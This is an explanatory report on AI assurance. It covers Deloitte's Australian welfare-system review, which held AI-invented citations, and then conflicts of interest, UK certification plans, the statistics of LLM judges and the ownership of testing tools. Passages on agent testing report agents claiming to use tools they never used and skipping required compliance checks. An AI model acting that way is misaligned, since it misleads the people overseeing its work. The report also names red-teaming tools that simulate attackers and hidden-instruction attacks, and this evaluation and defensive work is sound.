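Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of September 2, 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. DEWR had agreed that the team could analyze the system's code with ChatGPT-based tools in the department's own cloud account, but the July report did not disclose this. Deloitte traced the errors to a second use of AI, though many readers later assumed that the code-analysis tools had invented the references. Just before delivery, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte had not told DEWR about this second use, contrary to its own policy.

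A language model asked to "complete" a citation may make up the missing details, and an invented title looks as convincing as a real one. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the sources, but according to the letter, the team's review caught only some of the errors.

DEWR also looked at the references before it accepted the report. Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults on July 1, three days before delivery. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers, so somebody had evidently tried the links. But the footnotes for the invented works that later made the news had no links, so this check could not have exposed them.

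An outside academic found the errors. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a book supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside Crawford's field. He alerted journalists, and DEWR received questions from the Australian Financial Review on August 22.

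Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Its proposed statement to the press conceded only that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later, the newspaper asked about the main text, which also contained errors, contrary to Deloitte's first reply. The report quoted a federal judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

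Deloitte's report had cited one invented book in six footnotes, each with its own page range. In the corrections it proposed on August 22, Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same book chapter and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article on regulating welfare recipients' behavior with a real one on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office, plus a second source. If Deloitte could change these sources without changing the argument, the argument probably never depended on them.

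DEWR's staff then checked the references. In the Statement of Assurance, they marked 13 of 45 entries for review. Some had only a wrong date or a misspelled name, but five named works that did not exist or that the staff could not find. A random sample of 20 entries would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of those five. At ten minutes per reference, checking the sample would have taken a little over three hours, and DEWR could have done it in July without anyone who knew how to test AI.

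Even the later check missed errors. The staff approved a real article that Deloitte had placed in the wrong law journal. They also approved a web link that ended in a repeated site name and "+2", which looks like text pasted from a chatbot's search results. Confirming that a source exists is not enough, because someone has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

### Who knew what, and the refund

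Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a September letter that DEWR knew the nature and cause of the errors. DEWR (2025) denied this in a reply dated September 8, writing that Deloitte had apologized for poorly transcribed citations but had never told it that generative AI was the cause. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final installment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee.

Deloitte's explanations of its own review also differ. Deloitte said in its September letter that the team had reviewed the AI output in accordance with its training and policies but missed some errors. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter dated October 14, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letters leave it unclear whether Deloitte needed a better review procedure or closer supervision to make sure staff followed the one it had.

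Deloitte sent corrected documents on September 26, after a review under its chief risk officer, and DEWR published the corrected report a week later. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, lists further corrections on February 3, 2026, which suggests that the chief risk officer's review also missed some errors.

The Department of Finance learned of the problem from the press, according to a statement by the Greens (2025), an opposition party that wanted a larger refund. amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article, reports that the department then asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work. The department also asked Deloitte how independent its investigators were of the original team. By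 December, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and an inquiry into a possible breach of the government's supplier code was still open.

### Whether the main findings survived

The main technical findings survived the September corrections, which changed citations, the summary of the court case and some wording. Deloitte reaffirmed its conclusions, including that it could not provide assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The law requires an official to decide some questions before a penalty, such as whether a jobseeker had a reasonable excuse, but Deloitte found no function in the system that let an official do so. Years of quick fixes had also left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code.

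Three known incidents had affected at least 1,326 people. DEWR had called them "IT defects", but in two of them the code worked as designed and the design misrepresented the policy. A tester who compared the software only with its specification would have passed it. The other incident began when staff introduced a new fault while fixing an earlier one. Deloitte attributed this partly to the department's failure to follow its own rules for retesting after a change.

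Deloitte based this on the code, internal documents and interviews with staff, not on the invented books, and other evidence supports it. DEWR had disclosed the three incidents in February 2025, before Deloitte finished, and had paused several kinds of penalty because of doubts about the system. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a separate investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, found that some cancellations of payments had been unlawful. Like Deloitte's earlier review, it records 45 automated cancellations of a kind that DEWR had supposedly stopped.

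The details of the code analysis are harder to judge. The interviews and internal documents are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the work, and the ChatGPT-based tools could have missed faults or reported ones that were not there. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces another newspaper article, quotes an academic who thinks nobody can trust the recommendations because an AI did the core analysis. That goes too far for findings that DEWR and the Ombudsman reached by other means. The objection is stronger for recommendations that relied on legal and academic literature. For example, Deloitte cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney to support a modular redesign of the system, and the newspaper's source objected that the article argues against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte called the supposed conflict "misguided", but it had cited the article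 under the wrong title.

The diagnosis is useful to DEWR, but critics can dismiss the report because of its footnotes. Penalties for jobseekers are politically sensitive in Australia, so that makes the report less valuable to the department even if its technical findings are right.

### What the large firms sell as AI assurance

Deloitte (2026) announced a larger range of "AI Controls and Assurance" services in August. The firm offers to write a client's AI governance framework, assess risks, validate models, redesign controls, strengthen its internal audit team and report to outsiders on whether the client's controls work. Deloitte's US assurance leader, Frank Milano, describes part of the work as "assessing what their AI actually does".

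Some of these services examine how an organization manages AI, while others examine how a system behaves. A buyer can confuse them because firms call both assurance. One kind of management check is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization runs its AI work. Another is a SOC report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls, often those that protect customers' data. For the insurer with the claims chatbot, the services would differ roughly like this:

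| Service | What the assurer examines | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and records | A chatbot that gets the flood exclusion wrong although staff follow every policy |
| Report on controls, such as a SOC report | Whether stated controls exist and, in some reports, whether they worked over several months | Any failure that no control covers |
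| Model validation or application testing | The system's answers in chosen cases | Failures in other cases, or after an update |

Most of the services in Deloitte's announcement concern governance, controls and processes. Model validation is the clearest exception, but the announcement includes no sample sizes, methods or error rates, so a buyer cannot tell how thorough the validation is. The large firms can test how AI systems behave, as PwC did with Standard Chartered's email tool in the Singapore pilot.

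Management checks are useful too. A test of the insurer's chatbot might count its wrong answers, but it would not show whether anyone has the authority to switch the chatbot off. The insurer risks buying the first service in the table while believing it has bought the third. It can avoid this by asking how many conversations the firm will test, who will decide which answers are right and which version of the chatbot the results will cover. If the proposal leaves out these details, the firm is probably offering a management check.

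Asking these questions takes less skill than running the test, but judging the answers is harder than asking. Somebody at the insurer has to know, for example, that 50 conversations are too few to confirm an error rate below 1%.

### When the adviser is also the assessor

In the same announcement, Deloitte offers help with AI strategy, workshops where clients try out prototypes, and specialist delivery teams. It also works with technology suppliers to build controls into their products. A client could therefore hire the firm to choose an AI system, help install it and assess whether it works.

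Suppose a firm advises the insurer to buy the chatbot, installs it for $2 million and then offers to test it for $100,000. If the testers find that the chatbot misstates claim deadlines, they expose a fault in their colleagues' work. Accountants call this a *self-review threat*. The firm could also lose its next installation contract because of the finding, which is a *self-interest threat*. The self-interest threat remains even if another company installed this chatbot, because the firm may hope to install the next one.

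The firms also have commercial ties to AI developers. Paoli reports that Anthropic announced a partnership in October 2025 that included making Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. A client comparing models should know about this partnership, though it does not show that Deloitte would test a Claude-based chatbot less strictly.

Clients may keep buying AI advice from a firm after a failure. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador's premier called mistakes in a Deloitte report for the province unacceptable. The news site paNOW reported that federal officials still planned to pay Deloitte to define a reusable process for developing and deploying AI. The federal department said its contract covered different work. That distinction is fair, but both clients depend on the firm to check what it delivers.

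Accounting firms usually respond to worries about conflicts of interest by saying that they can separate the people who build systems from those who assess them, and that their assurance work must follow professional standards. The second argument has some force. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from designing the financial information systems of a listed company it audits. The profession's international ethics code also requires independence in formal assurance work generally. A software company that tests its own product has no comparable obligation.

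But these independence rules apply only to formal assurance engagements. The code still requires consultants to be objective, but not independent in the same way. Deloitte's Australian review was advisory, despite its title, so the standards that make an accountant's opinion more reliable than a consultant's did not apply to it. A buyer who wants that protection has to contract for a formal assurance engagement and probably pay more.

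Clients find it harder to verify that teams are separate. Deloitte described its chief risk officer's investigation as independent, but the investigators worked for the firm whose report they were checking, and the Department of Finance asked how separate they were from the project team. Standards also depend on enforcement. According to Paoli, the UK's accounting regulator warned in June 2025 that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Firms that overlook this in audits may well overlook it in consulting projects too, since regulators inspect audits but seldom see consulting work.

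Choosing a small specialist would not remove the conflict of interest, because the client still pays the tester, as employers and vendors do under New York's hiring law. A Big Four firm can better afford to lose a regional insurer as a client than a ten-person company can, which might make it more willing to report bad news. That depends on how the firm pays its partners, since the pay of the partner in charge may depend heavily on one client even if the firm's revenue does not.

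The insurer could reduce the problem by barring its assurer from installing or repairing the system for two years. It could also have the assurer report to the board instead of the department that wants the chatbot. The two-year ban would leave fewer firms to choose from, but it would make it harder for a firm to use a cheap test to sell an expensive repair.

### How large the British market is, and how good

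Buyers also need a way to tell competent assurers from incompetent ones. The UK government's September 2025 roadmap aims to provide one. According to the roadmap, the UK's AI assurance market has about 524 companies, which added an estimated £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. This figure is *gross value added*, the value of what companies produce minus what they spend on goods and services to produce it.

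The average is about £1.9 million per company, but it covers very different businesses. The roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the count of 524 presumably includes foreign companies and those that sell assurance alongside other products. Companies that act as third parties are a relatively small part of the market. The insurer therefore cannot conclude that 524 firms, or even 161, could test its chatbot.

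The government projects that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The projection is better evidence of the government's ambitions than of how much companies will pay for tests.

The roadmap describes the quality of AI assurance as unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but buyers cannot easily judge them, and none comes from an organization accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, which checks whether issuers are competent and impartial. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. That figure is only indirect evidence about the firms, since it concerns tools. Nobody seems to have tested British assurers by giving them the same faulty system and counting how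 many of its faults each one found.

Assurance is harder to do well when the assurer has limited access to information. An assurer may need to know what a system is supposed to do, what data went into it, how its model works, how the client monitors it and who approved changes. Clients hold this information back because it is commercially sensitive, because they want to launch quickly, or because they do not realize how risky their systems are. Some have never recorded it. Others could share too much and expose personal data that the assurer does not need.

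The insurer also cannot hand over what only the model's developer has, such as the training data. Secure computing environments could help by letting an outsider run tests without copying the model or the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. But access does not guarantee good work. In Australia, Deloitte could examine the system's code, read internal documents and interview staff, but its report still contained invented references.

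### Why the UK chose to certify people

To improve the quality of AI assurance, the government considered certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, probably AI auditors, because it considers auditing relatively mature.

Process certification would put a quality mark on a method, such as a bias audit. Firms with the same certificate would work in similar ways, making their results easier to compare. The government objected first to the cost. Certifying cybersecurity products under the international Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have decided it is too expensive. Assurance work also varies from client to client, and good methods for testing AI are still developing. A certificate could give the impression that experts agree on a method when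 they do not, and discourage firms from switching to a better method.

The government thought it was also too early to accredit firms. Assurers offer so many services that one set of requirements would not fit them all, and accreditors have few technical standards to apply. UKAS was already running a pilot with organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard covers how a company manages AI, so the pilot would not identify the firms best at testing a chatbot.

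One advantage of certifying individuals is that professional bodies and related qualifications already exist. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, had called for a register of AI assurers, and the government pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council as a model for setting professional standards in a new field. A person's certificate could also stay useful as methods change if the holder keeps learning. The government acknowledged that the plan depends on good training and that a regulated profession would be premature.

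Deloitte's experience is a reason to be cautious about this choice. Everyone on the Australian team had been trained to check AI output against sources, so certifying that they knew the rule would not have prevented the errors. Process certification addresses the problem more directly, because a certifier could ask for proof that someone had checked the output. The government argues that good practice is still unsettled, which is true of testing language models but not of checking footnotes.

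A professional register could still help if the body running it disciplined its members. Deloitte has not named the partner who left, so future clients cannot tell who was responsible. The professional body could record a serious failure on the register and suspend the person responsible, which would also give individual assurers a reason to resist pressure from clients or colleagues. For this to work, the body would have to investigate complaints and publish its decisions. The voluntary code of ethics in the roadmap would be only a first step.

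Singapore's choice to accredit firms gives buyers a list of approved firms sooner, but the criteria used to approve them may soon be out of date. The two approaches could work together, since a competent tester needs a firm that allows enough time for the test.

### What the British plan had delivered by late 2026

The government gave a consortium a year to develop a code of ethics and help draw up a skills framework, and also asked it to map the information that different assurance services need. BCS chairs the consortium, and techUK, a technology trade association, leads its industry advisory group. *One year on* (2026), techUK's page for a meeting on September 28, describes work under way on all three tasks but reports none as finished. The sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and enforce standards. Because techUK helps run the project, it had little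 reason to understate the consortium's progress.

The UK also has a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The center is supposed to help develop metrics that buyers can compare across assurers. The government had promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and said applications would open in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications".

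According to techUK, investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of AI assurance, though its page gives no figures. If techUK is right, companies will be buying more assurance before there is a professional certificate to look for. Until one exists, a buyer can ask a firm for an anonymized report from an earlier test and have someone who knows the subject check a sample of the report's claims.

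## Testing software and AI models that grade other AI models

A deployer can also run tests itself with software, much of it free. A testing tool sends prepared inputs to an AI application, collects the outputs, grades them and adds up the results. This makes tests easy to repeat, so the insurer with the claims chatbot could run the same 500 questions overnight after every change to its system prompt. The tool can make up for a lack of testers only to the extent that it can do the work without them.

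### How a testing tool works

OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a guide for programmers, uses the example of a model that sorts requests for technical help into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". The programmer writes instructions for the model and a file of test cases, each with a request and the label a person considers correct. A broken monitor is "Hardware", and a question about restaurants in Cleveland is "Other". The testing software sends each request to the model, and a rule checks whether the answer exactly matches the person's label. The programmer then reads the answers that failed, edits the instructions and runs the test again.

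The model passes all three cases in the guide's sample run. This confirms that the software works, but three cases are too few to reveal much about the model.

The insurer's chatbot is harder to grade because there are many correct ways to explain a flood exclusion. Rules written in code can check exact facts, such as whether the chatbot opened one claim or two. The insurer needs a claims handler or an LLM judge to grade the explanation. The LLM judge gets the question, the policy clause, the chatbot's answer and written instructions on what counts as a failure, and returns a grade.

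Some tools also generate their own attacks. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes one of them, Promptfoo, which simulates a user or an attacker, records which attempts succeed and refines them. It also checks whether the application makes promises it cannot keep, which for an insurer would include promising a payout the policy doesn't cover.

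The software runs the tests, logs the results and counts the passes and failures. Someone at the insurer still has to choose realistic customer questions, write the correct answers and decide which flaws count as failures, such as a wrong deadline but not a clumsy sentence. If that person thinks last year's deadline still applies, the software will fail correct answers and pass wrong ones, and the results will look normal. Someone also has to read the failed answers to find out whether the chatbot, the test case or the grader was wrong.

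The programming is probably the easiest part to find help with. Real Python's *LLM Evaluation in Python*, a tutorial from December 2026, teaches programmers to build a testing tool from scratch, with code checks and an LLM judge that they calibrate against human labels.

### The arithmetic of an LLM judge

Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of which are serious failures. The judge catches 80% of the failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the good answers (its *specificity*):

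| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of the answers, more than three times the true failure rate of 2%. Only a quarter of the flagged answers are real failures, and the judge misses four others. Still, at five minutes per answer, claims handlers could read the 65 flagged answers in about five and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The four missed failures are much harder to find. If the handlers also read a random 100 of the 935 answers that passed, they would have a 64% chance of seeing none of the four.

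The insurer can correct the overall rate if it knows how often the judge errs. The flagged answers are a mixture of failures caught and good answers wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the insurer's numbers, the corrected failure rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction adjusts the total but does not show which of the 65 flagged answers are real failures.

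Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a *calibration set*, answers that people have labeled. When failures are rare, small errors in these figures greatly change the estimated failure rate. If the handlers' labels put the judge's specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the formula gives a failure rate of 4.5%, and at 93% it gives −0.7%, which is impossible. To estimate specificity to within two points, the handlers would need to label about 460 good answers.

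Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the handlers need examples of failures. A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about ten failures. If the judge caught eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 49% to 94%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that correcting a judge's results with too few labels can produce impossible rates. Its judge checked whether items recommended by language models appeared in a catalog. For one film catalog, the estimate of how often the judge recognized titles outside the catalog rested on three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study also shows how errors can cancel out. The judge misgraded 24 items, but because it wrongly passed 8 and wrongly flagged 16, the errors partly canceled and its estimate of the share of items in the catalog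 was only four points too low. The people labeling the items could also see the judge's verdict, which may have pulled their labels toward it, so an insurer should hide the verdict from its claims handlers when they label items.

The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. If the judge's sensitivity were 20% instead of 80%, the insurer's denominator would shrink from 0.75 to 0.15. Underestimating specificity by two points would then give a corrected failure rate of −13%, and overestimating it by two points would give 14%, when the true rate is 2%.

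### Which errors judges miss

A sensitivity of 20% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on AI agents that handle customers' transactions, and the judge caught one in five faults. The study separates faults visible in a single turn from those that involve information carried across turns. For example, if a customer tells the insurer's chatbot that a pipe burst on Monday, and the chatbot later enters Thursday on the claim form, each turn looks fine when read alone.

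AI judges do much better when they have a reliable answer to compare with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched the evidence for a known one. Two doctoral students in security labeled 50 reports without seeing the judge's decisions, which matched their labels on 48.

An AI judge's agreement with human reviewers can depend heavily on the type of legal question. *LegalScope* (2026) compared the scores that a judge and human reviewers gave to answers from 28 groups of models. On public law exams, where the reviewers had reference answers, the correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). On real cases, it was 0.70 for the averages and only 0.31 for individual answers. The weak answers to real cases often cited plausible rules in fluent prose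 but left out a condition or added facts. Reviewers checked answers to only ten real-case prompts, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, a judge like this could more reliably help the insurer choose between two models than tell it whether one customer got the right answer.

AI judges are also weak at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on clinical notes of the kind AI scribes write for hospitals, first with planted errors and then with notes from real products. On the real notes, the judges caught more omissions but also raised many more false alarms, so a hospital would have to reset the alarm threshold using its own notes. On invented statements, one judge scored 0.939 for errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 for errors physicians selected. Planting errors is a convenient way to get enough failures for a calibration set,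 but it can make a judge look better than it is. The study did not measure how many of the errors doctors would have caught, so it does not show whether a judge is worse than review by doctors.

Combining an LLM judge with rules can catch many more faults than either does alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) put faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks, such as acting on the wrong patient. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If the two methods missed faults independently, both would miss about 4% (29% of 13%), which is close to the 3% they did miss. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The drawback of combining methods is that their false alarms also add up.

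A judge that only reads a transcript also cannot check what happened outside it. If the chatbot writes "I have opened your claim", the judge has to look in the claims system to find out whether it did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews judges that can run code, search documents or inspect files before deciding. These judges improved unevenly on simpler ones across the benchmarks the survey compares, but most of the comparison concerned which of two answers people prefer. That is a poor test of whether a judge can detect that a claim was never opened.

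### How product teams test

Few teams seem to rely on LLM judges alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) draws on a survey of 306 people who build AI agents and interviews with 20 teams. Among the agents already in use or in a pilot, 74% had their output checked by people, 52% by LLM judges and 42% by rules.

Those percentages come from only 31 respondents, recruited through the researchers' own networks, a course and industry events. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. The paper's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 39% used both people and judges, so the figure shows how many used human checking, not how many relied on it most.

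Every interviewed team that used a judge paired it with human review. Two of them sent answers to experts when the judge's confidence was low and had people check a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, nobody would notice when the judge was wrong but its confidence was high, a weakness that also appeared in Singapore's trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Some said that experts would need months to collect and label the data. The team behind an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval might learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval was late or money was lost.

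Most of these teams built on another company's model, so many were deployers as well as builders. But they had engineers and a product already in use, and a county hospital may have neither. The study ended in November 2025, and teams may trust AI judges more now that the models are better.

Testing does not help much if nobody can work out what to fix. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who worked on products that use language models. Many had evaluation results but could not use them to improve the product, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. A customer who clicks "thumbs down" on the insurer's chatbot might have received the wrong clause, a wrong reading of the right clause, or a correct answer they disliked.

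The people interviewed relied heavily on human judgment. Fifteen worked with subject experts, and twelve described informal "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and noted what felt wrong. Only three used LLM judges. One participant, who worked on voice assistants for cars, recalled tests in which engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result. The team has to agree on what the assistant is for before it can use any tool to determine whether such a result is a failure.

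Some teams had found ways to make test results more useful. One participant tied every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. The insurer could locate a fault by changing one part of the application at a time, for example by giving the chatbot the right clause instead of letting it search. This requires understanding how the application works, which people cannot learn from a dashboard of scores.

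The nineteen interviews, held between February and May 2025, cannot show how common the problem is. But van der Maden and colleagues cite a larger study at Microsoft with similar findings. Teams there spent about 77% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36% had what they considered proper evaluation mechanisms. If a company with Microsoft's resources struggled, a lack of software engineers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

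### Whether AI can take over the testing

An organization without testers would not need to hire any if an AI agent could design the test, run it and explain the results. There are good reasons to expect that agents will be able to do this. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and building a test is partly a software task. An agent can read an insurer's policy booklet and draft 500 questions and answers from it in less time than a claims handler needs to write ten. Even an agent less skilled than a professional evaluator would be useful, because many deployers currently have no evaluator.

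*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Researchers at Amazon's cloud business first asked general coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 AI agents. The assistants produced more than 12 measures per agent, many of them about speed or the amount of text instead of whether the agent had done its job. In some cases, the assistant's plan was to grade the meaning of answers, but its code counted keywords.

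The researchers then built EvalAgent, which gives a coding assistant step-by-step instructions for evaluation, reusable code and up-to-date software documentation. EvalAgent plans what to measure, writes test cases, adds code that records what the agent being tested does, runs the tests, grades the results and writes a report. The share of evaluations that ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt rose from 17.5% to 65%. Without the added evaluation knowledge, the share fell to 30%.

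This result supports both sides of the argument. The assistants could already program, so what they lacked was knowledge of what to measure, which many deployers also lack. But the researchers wrote down much of that knowledge and published it for anyone to use. EvalAgent's advantage over the other methods was also greatest when the user asked only in general terms for an evaluation of the agent, which is about all an organization without a tester could ask for.

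An evaluation counted toward the 65% if it ran on real data and gave informative results, whether or not those results were right, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the agents' faults the tests found. Three experts judged quality by comparing EvalAgent's evaluations with those of a coding assistant without the added knowledge. They didn't know which was which, and they preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons. An AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but matched them only half the time on the quality of the plans. The experts judged which of two evaluations looked better, but nobody put known faults into the 20 agents to see which ones the tests would catch.

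Newer models will probably push the success rate well above 65% and should also make better judges. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.5%, a judge would flag about 25 of the insurer's 1,000 answers. About 20 of those would be real failures, and the judge would usually miss none. But the insurer would need evidence that its judge was that good. To confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, handlers would have to label about 600 good answers and find that the judge had flagged none of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a calibration set can in principle serve for several versions of an application, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate on each. An improved chatbot's mistakes may be harder to catch, so the handlers would have to label some new answers too.

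Other gaps come from information the AI doesn't have. The policy may give customers 30 days to report a loss while handlers routinely accept reports a week late. If an agent drafts the expected answers from the policy alone, they won't reflect this practice. A test can also miss errors if the same model writes the expected answer, talks to the customer and grades the conversation, because it can misread the flood clause the same way each time. Using another company's model as the judge reduces this risk, though both models can still misread an ambiguous clause the same way.

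*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes that experts do their work before the test instead of during it. They write the difficult scenarios, the scoring guidelines and the rules for checking the record of what an agent did, and software then applies them repeatedly. In trials covering 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and programming, the software found agents that claimed to have used a tool they had never used, or that skipped a required compliance check. Software can confirm such failures from the record without a judge's opinion. Bousetouane's company makes the testing software. The trials did not compare the method with experts reviewing the same conversations by hand, so they don't show how much expert time it saves.

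AI will probably do most of the programming and reading that testing now requires. People will still have to decide what counts as failure, and label enough answers to show that the judge can recognize it, for some time after that. Automating the programming and reading would help the insurer a lot because its claims handlers already know the right answers, but it would be much less useful to a company that has laid off its experienced handlers.

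### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

A deployer that relies on testing software also relies on whoever owns it. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes testing software, and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents in businesses. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by the founders Webster and D'Angelo, says that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Many of these developers and teams use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

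OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting a range of providers and models. The Next Web reported a pledge to keep the project's current MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. OpenAI could release future versions under other terms, but users could keep the existing code and develop it themselves.

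So far, OpenAI appears to have kept these promises. Promptfoo's project page now describes the software as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT license, and it still lists Anthropic's models among those Promptfoo can compare. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) records a new release on October 25 and further code changes as late as November 9.

Cheating in OpenAI's favor would be risky, because outsiders can read the code, and a rule that checks for the right deadline works the same way for every company's model. OpenAI is more likely to neglect the software, for example by being slow to support a competitor's new features or by putting its best tests only into Frontier. A customer who tests an OpenAI agent with tools built into OpenAI's platform would be in much the same position as a hospital that checks a sepsis model with the model vendor's own software.

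An LLM judge might also favor models from its own developer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked for this and found almost no difference. The judge underestimated the share of items in the catalog by 4.1 points for models from its own company and 3.9 points for the others. But the judge only had to match titles to a catalog. Grading the tone or completeness of a chatbot's answer leaves more room for a preference, so the result doesn't rule out favoritism in that kind of grading.

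A more ordinary risk is that a vendor discontinues its testing product. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, the service in the help-desk example, and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers' existing tests would become read-only on October 31, about five months after the announcement, and the service would shut down on November 30.

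Users have to move their tests by hand. The migration guide had mentioned an export button, but a user called cboisen wrote in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they could not find it. The guide now explains how to recreate each test and advises users to validate any LLM judge again before relying on it. The insurer would have to compare the judge's grades with the handlers' labels again, which is quick if it has kept the labels and slow if they were stored only in the old service.

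Several open-source alternatives remain, according to Agent Security Index:

| Tool | Maintained by | License | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | General tests of language models and agents |
| Giskard | Giskard, which also sells a commercial platform | Apache 2.0 | Testing AI applications |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Scanning a model for security weaknesses |
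| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Scripted attacks over several turns |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | Attacks that hide instructions for an agent in its data |

NVIDIA and Microsoft also develop AI models, so their tools, garak and PyRIT, raise a similar conflict of interest. Inspect, from a government institute, is the clearest independent choice for general testing, but using it requires programming skill. Most of the other tools test for security weaknesses and would not show whether the chatbot explains the flood exclusion correctly.

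Commercial tools are also getting new owners. Agent Security Index lists the announced sales of SPLX to Zscaler, a security company, and of Enkrypt AI to Anaconda, a software company. It also lists an agreement by CrowdStrike, another security company, to buy Dreadnode. These buyers don't mainly sell language models, but any of them could raise prices or drop a product.

The insurer can limit its dependence on any of these companies by keeping its questions, correct answers and handlers' labels in ordinary files of its own. It could then run a sample of them in a second tool, with a judge from a different company, and have a handler read the answers that the two judges grade differently.

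## European Union law on what developers and deployers must each do

A deployer with testing software still decides how much to test. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will limit that freedom for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. The developer must test such a system before selling it, and the deployer must supervise its use. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of these duties to December 2027 or August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the act with the changes marked.

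### Which uses are high-risk

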